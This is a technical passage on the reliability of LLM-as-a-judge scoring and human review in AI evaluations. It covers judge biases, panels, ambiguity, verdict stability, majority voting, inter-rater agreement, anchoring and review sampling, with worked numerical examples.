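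Partial satisfaction was one of two main patterns found by reading the automatic judges' mistakes. In these cases, the judge accepts a response that meets only part of the criterion. One criterion required a table row to give a study's title, its use of the F-test (a statistical test), and its treatment of industry diversification. The judge Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead.

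Requirement expansion is the opposite error, in which the judge applies a requirement that is not in the criterion. One report described GitHub filters that detect matches with public code. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, failed the report for not explicitly calling the filters a necessary safeguard, although the criterion did not require those words.

A judge can be strict on one kind of task and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding records, where it often treated optional steps as required, but lenient with research reports. The reverse was true of Claude Opus 4.7. A correction based on a judge's bias on one kind of task therefore may not work on another.

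Telling the judge to be stricter also had mixed results. On coding records, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues tested this on a fifth of their cases. That sample would include only about 30 coding records that did not meet their criterion, so small differences between prompts could be due to chance.

Evaluators can save money by asking a judge about several criteria in one call, but this can make the judge less accurate. On coding records, all six models that Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate with four or five criteria per call, and Kimi K2.6's accuracy fell by 31 points with four. On research reports, which are much shorter, the changes were small and mixed.

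### Simple and elaborate grading methods

Judges can also give grades, such as a mark from 1 to 5, instead of yes-or-no verdicts. At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of setting up a judge for this work:

- A single rubric gives the judge all the guidance in one prompt.
- Metaprompting has a language model rewrite the guidance first.
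- The list-of-items method has the judge work through the guidance as a list.
- Criteria decomposition breaks the guidance into a tree of smaller questions.
- Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to search for a better prompt automatically.

The study tested each method with several judge models on four sets of responses that experts had already graded. One set consisted of argumentative essays, two covered biology, and the fourth tested whether models comply with harmful requests. The measure was the average distance between the judge's grade and the expert's, adjusted to make results comparable across the sets.

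The single rubric did best, reducing the average distance by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges. Criteria decomposition consistently did worse than simpler methods. Metaprompting and prompt optimisation often added noise or overfitted to the artificial examples that Dev and colleagues used to tune them. The list of items sometimes helped with smaller models and tasks with many criteria, but had no consistent advantage.

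In several cases, the single rubric was at least as accurate as people without expert training and cost less than a thousandth as much. The comparison with people came from a small pilot, so it is weaker evidence than the ranking of the methods.

Dev and colleagues asked judges for something different than Peng and colleagues did, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Peng and colleagues, who found that judges do better with one criterion at a time, wanted a separate verdict on each criterion, often from a record tens of thousands of tokens long. A judge searching such a record for several things at once can easily miss one. Dev and colleagues wanted one overall grade. A method that breaks that grade into parts has to combine them again, and the combination may not reflect how an expert would weigh them. An evaluator who needs an overall grade therefore has good reason to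 start with a single rubric, while one who needs to know which criteria a long record meets should ask about them separately.

The average distance also leaves out the direction of the errors. If a judge gives half the essays a point too many and the other half a point too few, its average grade is right. A judge that gives every essay a point too many has the same average distance, but its average grade is a point too high. To trust a judge's scores, the evaluator needs to know both the average distance and the error in the average grade.

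### Panels of different judges

A panel of judges might outvote each member's errors if the judges make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues' data offer some support for this, since the errors of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. Peng and colleagues tested repeated votes by a single judge, which the next section covers, but not a mixed panel. A panel's gain therefore has to be estimated from the overlap, which is consistent with a wide range of gains.

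Suppose three judges mark the same 1,000 responses as pass or fail. Each makes 120 errors, and each pair shares 40. Any two judges then misjudge 200 different responses between them, and both misjudge 20% of those. This overlap is low, but if the errors were independent, each pair would share only about 14 (0.12 × 0.12 × 1,000).

A majority vote of three judges is wrong whenever at least two of them are wrong. The overlap in errors between pairs of judges is not enough to count these cases, because the count also depends on how many errors all three share.

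| Errors that all three judges share | Errors in the majority vote | Split votes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 240 |
| 20 | 80 | 240 |
| 0 | 120 | 240 |

The panel makes a third as many errors as a single judge in the first row, but just as many in the last row, while costing three times as much. An evaluator can tell which row better describes the panel only by checking its verdicts against human labels.

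A majority of judges can also share a bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was lenient on both coding records and research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was also lenient on coding records, and GPT-5.4 was also lenient on research reports. In each case, the two lenient judges could outvote the strict one, so the panel's score might still be too high.

The split votes may be more useful than the majority verdict. In all three rows, the judges disagree on 240 responses. If people read those and label them correctly, the only errors left are the ones all three judges share, at most 40. Reviewers should still read a sample of the unanimous verdicts, because any remaining errors are there.

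## Ambiguous responses and unstable verdicts

Sending split votes to human reviewers works when each response has a correct label. Some responses have none, so people and judge models can give different verdicts without any of them being wrong. A judge may also change its verdict when it reads the same response again, which is a separate problem that needs a different remedy.

### What makes a response ambiguous

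A response is ambiguous only if more than one label is defensible under the marking rule, so disagreement between reviewers is not enough to show ambiguity. Reviewers may well disagree about a long proof with a subtle error, for example, because the error is hard to spot, even though only one label is defensible. Reviewers may also agree on an ambiguous response, as when two of them both happen to give a borderline response the benefit of the doubt.

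Whether a response is ambiguous depends on the scoring rule as well as the text. The lock-picking response in the first section, which refuses and then partly helps, is ambiguous under the rule "pass if the model declines" but clearly fails under the rule "fail if the response explains any part of how lock-picking works".

A right answer with wrong reasoning is also ambiguous. A model that has to simplify 16/64 might cross out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is correct by accident. If the rule is to compare only the final answer with the key, the response passes. If the rule is "pass if the model solves the problem correctly", one reviewer could pass it for the answer and another could fail it for the method.

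Conflicting final answers are harder to score. Suppose the question is how many days there are from 3 June to 10 June, and the key is 7. If a model reaches 7 in its working but ends with "so the answer is 8", it clearly fails under a rule to mark only the last answer. But no rule about position helps if a model writes "7, or 8 if you count both dates", because the question did not specify how to count. One reviewer could pass that response for including the key, while another could fail it for not choosing.

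Toxicity labels can depend on facts outside the text. "You absolute idiot" may be a joke between friends or an insult to a stranger. A reviewer who sees only those three words cannot tell which, however precise the definition of toxicity is.

### Vague rules, missing information and disagreement on principle

In the lock-picking case, the rule is vague because it doesn't specify how much help a model can give and still count as declining. In the "idiot" case, the reviewer lacks information. A third cause is disagreement on principle, where reviewers have all the facts and understand the rule but may weigh things differently, such as when judging whether a blunt but accurate answer to a grieving person is "helpful".

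(The terms vary. Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, reserve "ambiguity" for missing information and "vagueness" for an unclear line. They call the resulting condition, in which an item has more than one correct response, "task indeterminacy".)

The remedy for an unstable verdict depends on its cause. An evaluator can rewrite a vague rule, or show reviewers the rest of the conversation if they lack information. If reviewers disagree on principle, neither step will resolve it, but the evaluator can choose one side and write it into the rule, or report how opinion is divided.

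### One label or every reasonable label

Most labelling tasks use forced choice, where each reviewer must pick exactly one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking reviewers instead for a response set, every label they consider reasonable.

Suppose Ana and Ben both think the lock-picking response could reasonably pass or fail. If they have to pick one label, Ana gives the model the benefit of the doubt and picks "pass", while Ben is cautious and picks "fail". The data then show a disagreement, although their opinions are the same. If they were asked for response sets instead, both would answer "pass or fail". Forced choice can also hide a real difference. Cara thinks only "pass" is reasonable, but she picks the same label as Ana.

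This matters when an evaluator uses human labels to choose a judge model. In the following example, people and two judges label 100 comments.

| | 30 clearly toxic comments | 30 borderline comments | 40 clearly harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Accept only "toxic" | Accept both, pick "not toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" |
| Judge A | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts both, picks "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" |
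| Judge B | Accepts only "toxic" for 20 and only "not toxic" for 10 | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" |

Judge A accepts exactly the same labels as people on all 100 comments, while Judge B is wrong about ten clear ones. Forced choice still ranks B higher, because B matches people on 90 comments and A on only 70. A website that hides every comment people could reasonably call toxic should hide 60. Judge A's response sets identify all 60, and Judge B's identify only 20. If the website hides only comments that are toxic on every reasonable reading, it should hide 30. A's response sets identify all 30, and B's again identify only 20.

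The argument for A holds only if people label borderline comments arbitrarily. If the website's operators want to copy people's habit of giving the benefit of the doubt, and will ask the judge for a single label, B is the better choice.

With several reviewers, the evaluator calculates the share whose response sets include a label and applies the label if that share reaches a chosen threshold. If three of five reviewers include "toxic", the comment counts as toxic at a threshold of 50% but not at 80%. To compare a judge with people, the evaluator can take the difference between their shares for each label, add up the squared differences to get a distance for each item, and average the distances over all items. Suppose 60% of people and 90% of the judge's repeated answers include "toxic", while 80% of people and 50% of the judge's answers include "not toxic". The distance for that comment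 is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

Collecting more forced choices and keeping the percentages does not show whether reviewers would have accepted both labels. Suppose six of ten reviewers pick "toxic" and four pick "not toxic". All ten might accept both labels and have picked one almost at random, which suggests a vague rule. Or six might accept only "toxic" and four only "not toxic", which suggests a disagreement on principle. The share who find "toxic" reasonable is 100% in the first case and 60% in the second.

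### How much the usual agreement measures cost

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. For each task, they chose a judge by its agreement with people's forced choices, then chose again by agreement with response sets. They compared how well the chosen judges did what an evaluator would need, such as deciding which outputs to filter or estimating how many have some property. The judges chosen by forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. In one example, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth by agreement with forced choices.

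The 31% is the largest loss Guerdan and colleagues found, and it depends on an assumption about which labels people would have accepted. The existing datasets contained people's single picks but not their response sets, so the researchers reconstructed the sets by assuming a probability that someone who picked one label would also have accepted the other. They repeated the analysis for a range of probabilities. The judges could give both kinds of answer, and they differed in how they chose between labels they considered reasonable. It would be surprising if people always chose the same way as the judges, so the problem is probably real, but its size on a particular task is uncertain until someone asks people for response sets.

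In the guide to the study's software, Guerdan suggests collecting both kinds of rating for only about 100 items, which is enough to estimate the response sets for the rest of a dataset reasonably well. Naming every reasonable label may be easier than struggling to choose one on a yes-or-no task, but it probably takes longer when there are many possible labels.

### Would a fuller rubric solve the problem?

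Guerdan and colleagues partly agree with the objection that evaluators should write better rules instead of measuring the confusion that bad ones cause. They recommend specifying a task fully where possible. Guerdan adds that more context and sharper definitions can reduce the confusion, but that it's often difficult to eliminate for properties such as helpfulness and relevance.

A more detailed rubric helps most when the original rule is vague, as in the lock-picking example, but the new rule may measure something slightly different. "Fail if the response explains any part of how lock-picking works" gives consistent labels, but it also fails a model that declines and mentions only that locks contain pins. When reviewers disagree on principle, a stricter rule produces agreement by requiring some of them to set aside their own judgement. That may be reasonable for a company applying its own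 policy, but the score then measures compliance with that policy, and people who reject the policy have no reason to accept the score.

Another suggestion is to add a "maybe" option. On a yes-or-no task, this gives the same information as a response set, provided the instructions define "maybe" as "both labels are reasonable". Without that definition, some reviewers will choose "maybe" because they are tired or don't know the subject. The option also works less well on longer scales. Two labels have three possible response sets, but a scale from 1 to 5 has 31, and a single "maybe" doesn't show whether a reviewer was torn between 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5.

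The evaluator must still decide how to count the ambiguous responses. Suppose that 55 of 100 responses clearly pass, 30 clearly fail and 15 could reasonably be labeled either way. The score is 55% if those 15 count as fails and 70% if they count as passes. Unreadable responses produced a similar range in the previous section, but human review could narrow it. More review does not narrow this range, so the evaluator should report either the whole range or a single figure with the counting rule.

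### Asking the same judge again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested the consistency of judge models by having three open-weight models judge the same texts three times with the same prompt and settings. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good.

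Two of their tasks required a choice between fixed labels. In SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with the article it summarises. In MT-Bench, it reads two models' conversations with a user and decides which is better or declares a tie.

| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

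Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same MT-Bench verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In a third task, SummEval, the judges rate four qualities of a summary from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen3 were consistent in their marks for coherence and factual accuracy, but all three judges were inconsistent on fluency. Running the judges up to ten times did not change this pattern, as one would expect, because extra runs measure a judge's consistency more precisely without improving it.

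Marks on a scale also varied in a larger study, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), in which 12 judges scored responses to 5,000 prompts, rating each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For the steadiest judges, 70% to 80% of the scores matched the judge's most common score for that response, compared with only 40% to 50% for the least steady. The judges also gave almost everything high marks. On a scale from 1 to 10, several gave an average of 7 or 8 even to responses labeled in the dataset as the worse of a pair, so a change of one point could easily reverse the order of a good response and a mediocre one.

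All of these judges are open-weight models from 2025 or earlier. In both studies, larger or newer judges were generally steadier, so current leading models may be steadier still.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared their scores with the average from nine people.

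| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Typical spread between repeats | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Average distance from people's score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score minus people's average | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |
| Correlation with people's scores | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Llama was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the errors, because the nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. The two judges' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with people's scores, so agreement between the judges would not have shown that they were accurate.

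This is an extreme case. The judges were small and old by 2026 standards, and the responses came from a version of GPT-2 and were mostly very short. The result proves that a judge can be highly consistent but inaccurate, but it doesn't show how often this happens with modern judges. Even for these two judges, accuracy depended on the subject. Qwen's correlation with people was 0.68 on factual questions and 0.13 on writing.

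### Do unstable verdicts reveal ambiguous responses?

If a judge's verdicts varied mainly on ambiguous responses, evaluators could find those responses by running the judge several times on each response and sending people only the ones with mixed verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest that loosely defined tasks may cause some of the instability they found, but they did not test whether the unstable verdicts were on ambiguous responses.

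Their results by task are mixed on whether judges are less consistent where people disagree. On MT-Bench, where the judges were least consistent, people also disagreed with one another (alpha = 0.48). On SummEval, however, experts agreed less about relevance (0.40) than about fluency (0.59), yet it was on fluency that all three judges were inconsistent. Differences between whole tasks are also weak evidence about individual responses.

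Whether a response is ambiguous is probably only loosely related to whether its verdict changes between runs. For example, a judge that passes anything beginning with a refusal will give such a response the same verdict every time, even if the response is ambiguous. A judge that can't follow a difficult proof may give it different verdicts across runs, even though only one label is defensible.

Even a strong link between unstable verdicts and ambiguity would leave many ambiguous responses undetected. Suppose a judge's verdict changes between runs on 200 of 1,000 responses, and 40% of those are ambiguous, compared with 10% of the other 800. Responses with unstable verdicts are then four times as likely to be ambiguous, but each group contains 80 ambiguous responses. Reviewers who read only the unstable group would miss half of the ambiguous responses. To measure the link for a particular judge,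 an evaluator can sample both groups and ask several people to list every reasonable label for each response.

### Averaging several verdicts

The variance formula from the earlier section on averaging can include the judge. Suppose the evaluator collects K responses to each of n items and J verdicts on each response. Let q be the probability that the judge passes a particular response. The verdict variance, V, is the average of q × (1 − q) over all responses. W is now the variance of q between responses to the same item, and B is the variance between items. If the verdicts are independent:

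variance of the score = (B + W/K + V/(K × J)) / n

As before, the B term drops out for benchmark accuracy. With one verdict per response, W and V together make up the run-to-run variance in the earlier formula.

The table applies the formula to 100 items with B = 0.10, W = 0.10 and V = 0.05. V would have that value if the judge were equally likely to give either verdict on a fifth of the responses and gave each of the others the same verdict every time.

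| Responses per item | Verdicts per response | Total verdicts | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 3.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 5 | 500 | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 1 | 500 | 1.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 5 | 2,500 | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |

Five responses with one verdict each are much better than one response with five verdicts, because new responses reduce both W and V. Extra verdicts make sense mainly when responses are expensive. If a response costs c_response and a verdict costs c_verdict, minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives:

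best J = √( (V / W) × (c_response / c_verdict) )

With the values in the table, V/W is 0.5. If an agent's attempt costs $5 and a verdict costs 10 cents, the best number of verdicts is √(0.5 × 50), or five. If a response costs no more than a verdict, one verdict is enough.

The formula leaves out the judge's bias, which neither K nor J reduces. Suppose the judge's long-run score is six points too high. The typical total error is the square root of the variance plus the squared bias, so for benchmark accuracy it is 7.1 points with one response and one verdict per item. With five of each, it is 6.2 points. The evaluator has paid for 25 times as many verdicts to remove less than a point of error. (For an ambiguous response, the bias has no definite value until the evaluator decides how to count it.)

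An evaluator can sometimes remove V without querying the judge again by using the judge's token probabilities, as Miller does for one-token answers. If the judge outputs only a number, the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, equals the average of unlimited verdicts at temperature 1. Girrbach and colleagues found that this matched or improved on ordinary scores when judges had to pick the better of two responses, with gains of up to five percentage points in average accuracy. Some of the gain probably comes from avoiding ties, which were very common with whole-number scores. The method failed completely with one judge, Prometheus, which did not follow the prompt.

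### Majority votes

Many evaluators take the majority of a judge's verdicts instead of the average. Suppose the judge labels an easy response correctly with probability 80%, independently each time. The majority of five verdicts is then correct with probability 94%. On a hard response, where the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is correct with probability 32%. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict the judge gives more often, so it helps only where the judge is more likely to be right than wrong. In a mix of these two kinds of response, voting lowers overall accuracy if fewer than about 37% are easy.

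The votes alone do not show which kind of response the judge is scoring, because a four-to-one split looks the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured the effect on SummaC, using balanced accuracy against human labels. They compared the average single run with the majority vote of three runs and with a run without random sampling.

| Judge | Single run | Majority of three | No sampling |
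|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting helped all three judges, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, so they were right more often than wrong on enough of the responses for voting to help. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning sampling off makes judges less accurate, but the evidence is thin because each figure without sampling is within about one standard deviation of the single-run average. It is safer to conclude that turning sampling off makes the verdicts repeatable but gives up the gain from voting.

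A vote can improve accuracy on individual responses and still make the overall score less accurate. Suppose that 50 of 100 responses are correct, and that the judge passes each correct response with probability 80% and each wrong one with probability 60%. It is then right about the wrong responses only 40% of the time.

| | True value | One verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with the right label | 100 | 60 | 63 |
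| False fails | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| False passes | 0 | 30 | 34 |
| Score | 50% | 70% | 81% |

The majority vote labels three more responses correctly than a single verdict, but it adds 11 points to the bias because it removes most of the false fails that offset false passes. Averaging the five verdicts would have left the expected score at 70%. An evaluator who wants the best label for each response may therefore prefer a majority vote, but one who wants an average score should first use human labels to check how voting affects it.

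## How reliable human review is and how it should be organised

Reviewers misread responses too, so evaluators can use human labels to find a scorer's mistakes only if the labels are accurate. They rarely have a better standard to check the labels against, so they usually measure how often reviewers agree. Low agreement is a clear warning, but reviewers may also agree because they make the same mistakes, especially if they all saw the scorer's verdict first.

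### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of responses that two reviewers label the same way. Some of it is luck. If nearly every response passes, two people who pass almost everything without reading it will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table shows two cases in which two reviewers agree on 92 of 100 responses. In the first, each reviewer passes 50 responses, and in the second, each passes 94.

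| | Half pass | 94% pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers pass | 46 | 90 |
| Both reviewers fail | 46 | 2 |
| Reviewers disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

The low kappa in the last column reflects real disagreement about which responses failed. Each reviewer failed six responses, but only two were failed by both, so an evaluator can't rely on these labels to find the failures. The disagreement matters less if the evaluator needs only the pass rate, which both reviewers put at 94%.

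Kappa also depends on the share of responses that truly pass. Suppose two reviewers each label 95% of responses correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the responses truly pass, but only 0.49 if 94% do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns about this effect in its guidance on studies of diagnostic tests and recommends reporting agreement on positive and negative results separately. In the 94% case, this would show that the reviewers agree less often on fails than on passes.

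Krippendorff's alpha, which the previous section used for judge models, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

It gives almost the same values as kappa for the two columns above, but it also works with more than two reviewers, missing labels and grades on a scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, it can weight disagreements by their squared distance, so that a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

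An evaluator can also ask reviewers to label some responses again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier labels. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree on 10% of responses. If each also contradicts their own earlier label on 10%, careless slips could explain the whole disagreement, and extra labels would help. If each contradicts themselves on only 2%, they are probably reading the rule differently, and the evaluator should look at the rule. Reviewers who label consistently can still be wrong, as judge models can, because they may repeat the same mistake.

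### Two authors and 235 responses

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to write in a warmer style and used GPT-4o to judge whether the models' answers were correct. To check GPT-4o's judgements, two of the authors labelled 235 responses using the same criteria.

| Pair | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
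| The two authors | 95.7% | 0.917 |
| Judge and first author | 90.2% | 0.814 |
| Judge and second author | 86.0% | 0.733 |

These results rate well on a widely used scale, which calls a kappa above 0.8 "almost perfect" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", but the underlying counts are more informative. If all three labelled every response, the authors disagreed with each other on 10, and the judge disagreed with the first author on 23 and the second on 33. This is possible only if the judge sided with the first author on all 10 disputed responses and contradicted both authors on 23 others, or about one in ten of the responses on which the authors agreed.

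Warmth training raised the models' error rate by 7.4 points on average. If the judge makes mistakes equally often on warm and original models, its errors shrink that gap but can't create it, but if friendly wording makes the judge stricter, its errors could create part of the gap. An overall kappa doesn't test for this directly. The sample covered both kinds of model, so comparing the judge with people separately for each would.

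The two reviewers had also designed the study together, and people who know the marking rule less well might agree less.

### When reviewers see the model's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It matters here because many evaluators try to save time by having people check a model's labels instead of writing their own.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how suggested labels affect human labelling in an experiment with 410 online workers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccine decisions, using a list of 20 themes, with five people labelling each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

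| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Average time per annotation | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

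The suggestions also changed which themes workers found in the conversations. By majority vote, unaided workers applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while workers who saw text suggestions applied it to 19. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference to how many they accepted. The suggestions did not save time, although workers may have spent some of the extra seconds rating them.

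The experiment shows that once reviewers had seen GPT-4's suggestions, their labels were no longer independent of GPT-4 or of each other. The labels therefore could not serve as an independent check on the model, and a high kappa among reviewers who have all seen the same suggestions is weak evidence that they are right. The experiment does not show that the suggestions made the labels worse, because several themes could reasonably fit an excerpt. Experts, or people with a clearer task, might be less influenced by the suggestions.

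A comparison on a more factual task supports the same conclusion. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) runs shared tests of search systems, and one in 2024 covered systems that write answers with citations. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how trained reviewers judged whether each cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. For 22 topics they did this from scratch, and for 14 others they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

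| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement with GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa, calculated from the published percentages | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The topics differed, so some of the gap may come from easier topics in the second group. Agreement on how the 45 systems ranked for citing their sources did not rise. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings match, was 0.88 from scratch and 0.79 with editing.

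Another person, working without help, re-read 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the reviewers. This person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original reviewer 31% for labels made from scratch, and 52% and 37% for edited labels. Re-reading disagreements can show which of two labellers is right more often, because any mistake they share counts equally against both, but it can't show how often either is right. The result here also depends on one person's reading.

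Reviewers can still use a model's help if they record their own labels first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what people's words reveal about them, reviewers saw the model's labels only after recording their own. The model found examples that people had missed. For instance, it labelled an Italian speaker's "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian.

### Attention, fatigue and expertise

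Many human errors come from careless reading. Thakur and colleagues found reviewers who answered "no support" when the supporting statement was in the middle or at the end of the passage. Others answered "full support" for passages that gave none, possibly because they already believed the sentence being checked. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same.

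Long sessions probably make lapses more common, but these examples do not show fatigue, which would appear as errors that increase over a session. An evaluator can test for it by having reviewers label some of the morning's responses again in the afternoon and comparing the labels. Mixing the models' responses in random order is an easy precaution. If reviewers read all of model A's responses while fresh and all of model B's while tired, fatigue would bias the comparison.

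Reviewers' expertise can also change how good a judge model looks. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human labels from 20 datasets in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. When people graded on a scale, every model's grades correlated better with non-experts' grades than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. But the experts and non-experts mostly graded different datasets, so harder tasks for the experts could explain part of the difference. Even so, a judge model that matches non-experts may not match experts. In some of RAND's tests, people without expert training graded no better than a cheap judge model.

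How much agreement to expect depends on the task. Bavaresco and colleagues also estimated how closely one person's labels match the combined labels of a group. Kappa ranged from 1.0 on a task about reasoning strategies to 0.27 on one about the safety of chatbot conversations. A fixed target such as 0.8 would be too easy for the first task and perhaps unattainable for the second, where people may have principled disagreements.

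### Choosing which responses to review

An evaluator who can't have people read every response has to choose which ones they will read. Suppose a scorer has marked 1,000 responses. It flags 100 as doubtful, perhaps because several judges disagreed, and 30% of those marks are wrong. Of the other 900 marks, 3% are wrong. That makes 30 errors among the flagged responses and 27 among the rest.

The table shows how many of the 57 errors remain when a reviewer's label replaces the scorer's mark.

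| Responses reviewed | Number of reviews | Errors left if reviewers are perfect | Errors left if reviewers mislabel 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| Random 100 | 100 | 51 | 56 |
| All 100 flagged | 100 | 27 | 32 |
| All flagged and a random 100 of the rest | 200 | 24 | 34 |
| All 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

Reviewing the flagged responses removes far more errors per hour than anything else. With imperfect reviewers, it even leaves fewer errors than reading everything, because a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time does worse on the clear responses than a scorer that is wrong 3% of the time. (Real reviewers are probably more accurate on clear responses than on doubtful ones, so the table exaggerates this.)

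Without a random check of the clear responses, nobody would know about the 27 errors remaining among them. The check itself hardly changes the number of errors and can even add a few. Perfect reviewers would find about three errors in a random 100 of the 900 clear responses, which suggests 27 in total, with a standard error of about 15. Reviewing 300 would reduce that standard error to about 7.

Flags can also distort a comparison between models. If one model's style triggers more flags, reviewers will correct more of the errors in its scores than in the other model's.

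OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes a large review of benchmark tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as possibly broken, for instance because a test was too strict. Two separate reviews then covered only those 286 tasks.

In one review, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed their own opinions from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before they could see the automated analysis, and they escalated disagreements. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

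The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The counts don't show whether the engineers noticed faults that the agents missed or judged the tests more strictly, because there was no third standard to compare the reviews with.

Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the set is broken assumes that the filter missed few faults. If 5% of the unflagged tasks were also broken, that would add about 22 broken tasks. Even if reviewers checked a random sample of 60 unflagged tasks and found none broken, they could only just rule out a rate above 5%, by the rule for rare failures in the section on comparing models.

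### Why rechecking only the disagreements is biased

A common way to check a scorer is to have people label a sample, compare their labels with the scorer's marks, and review only the disagreements a second time. This focuses the second review on responses where the person or the scorer must be wrong, but it misses responses where both made the same mistake.

Suppose a scorer marks 900 of 1,000 responses correctly (90%) and human reviewers label 950 correctly (95%). An expert who is always right then rechecks every disagreement between them and corrects any wrong human label. The scorer's apparent accuracy against the corrected labels depends on how many of the reviewers' 50 errors are also among its own 100.

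| Human errors that the scorer shares | Disagreements | Agreement before rechecking | Agreement after rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 150 | 85% | 90% |
| 5 of 50 (independent errors) | 140 | 86% | 90.5% |
| 25 of 50 | 100 | 90% | 92.5% |
| 50 of 50 | 50 | 95% | 95% |

The true figure is 90% in every row. When errors are independent, human mistakes make the scorer look worse than it is, and rechecking brings the estimate much closer to the truth. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, a study of the same problem in medicine, also found that unreliable expert readings make a test look less accurate than it is. But when the scorer shares the reviewers' errors, it still looks too good after rechecking. Shared errors are likely when the same feature, such as a confident tone, misleads both, and even more likely if the reviewers saw the scorer's verdict before deciding.

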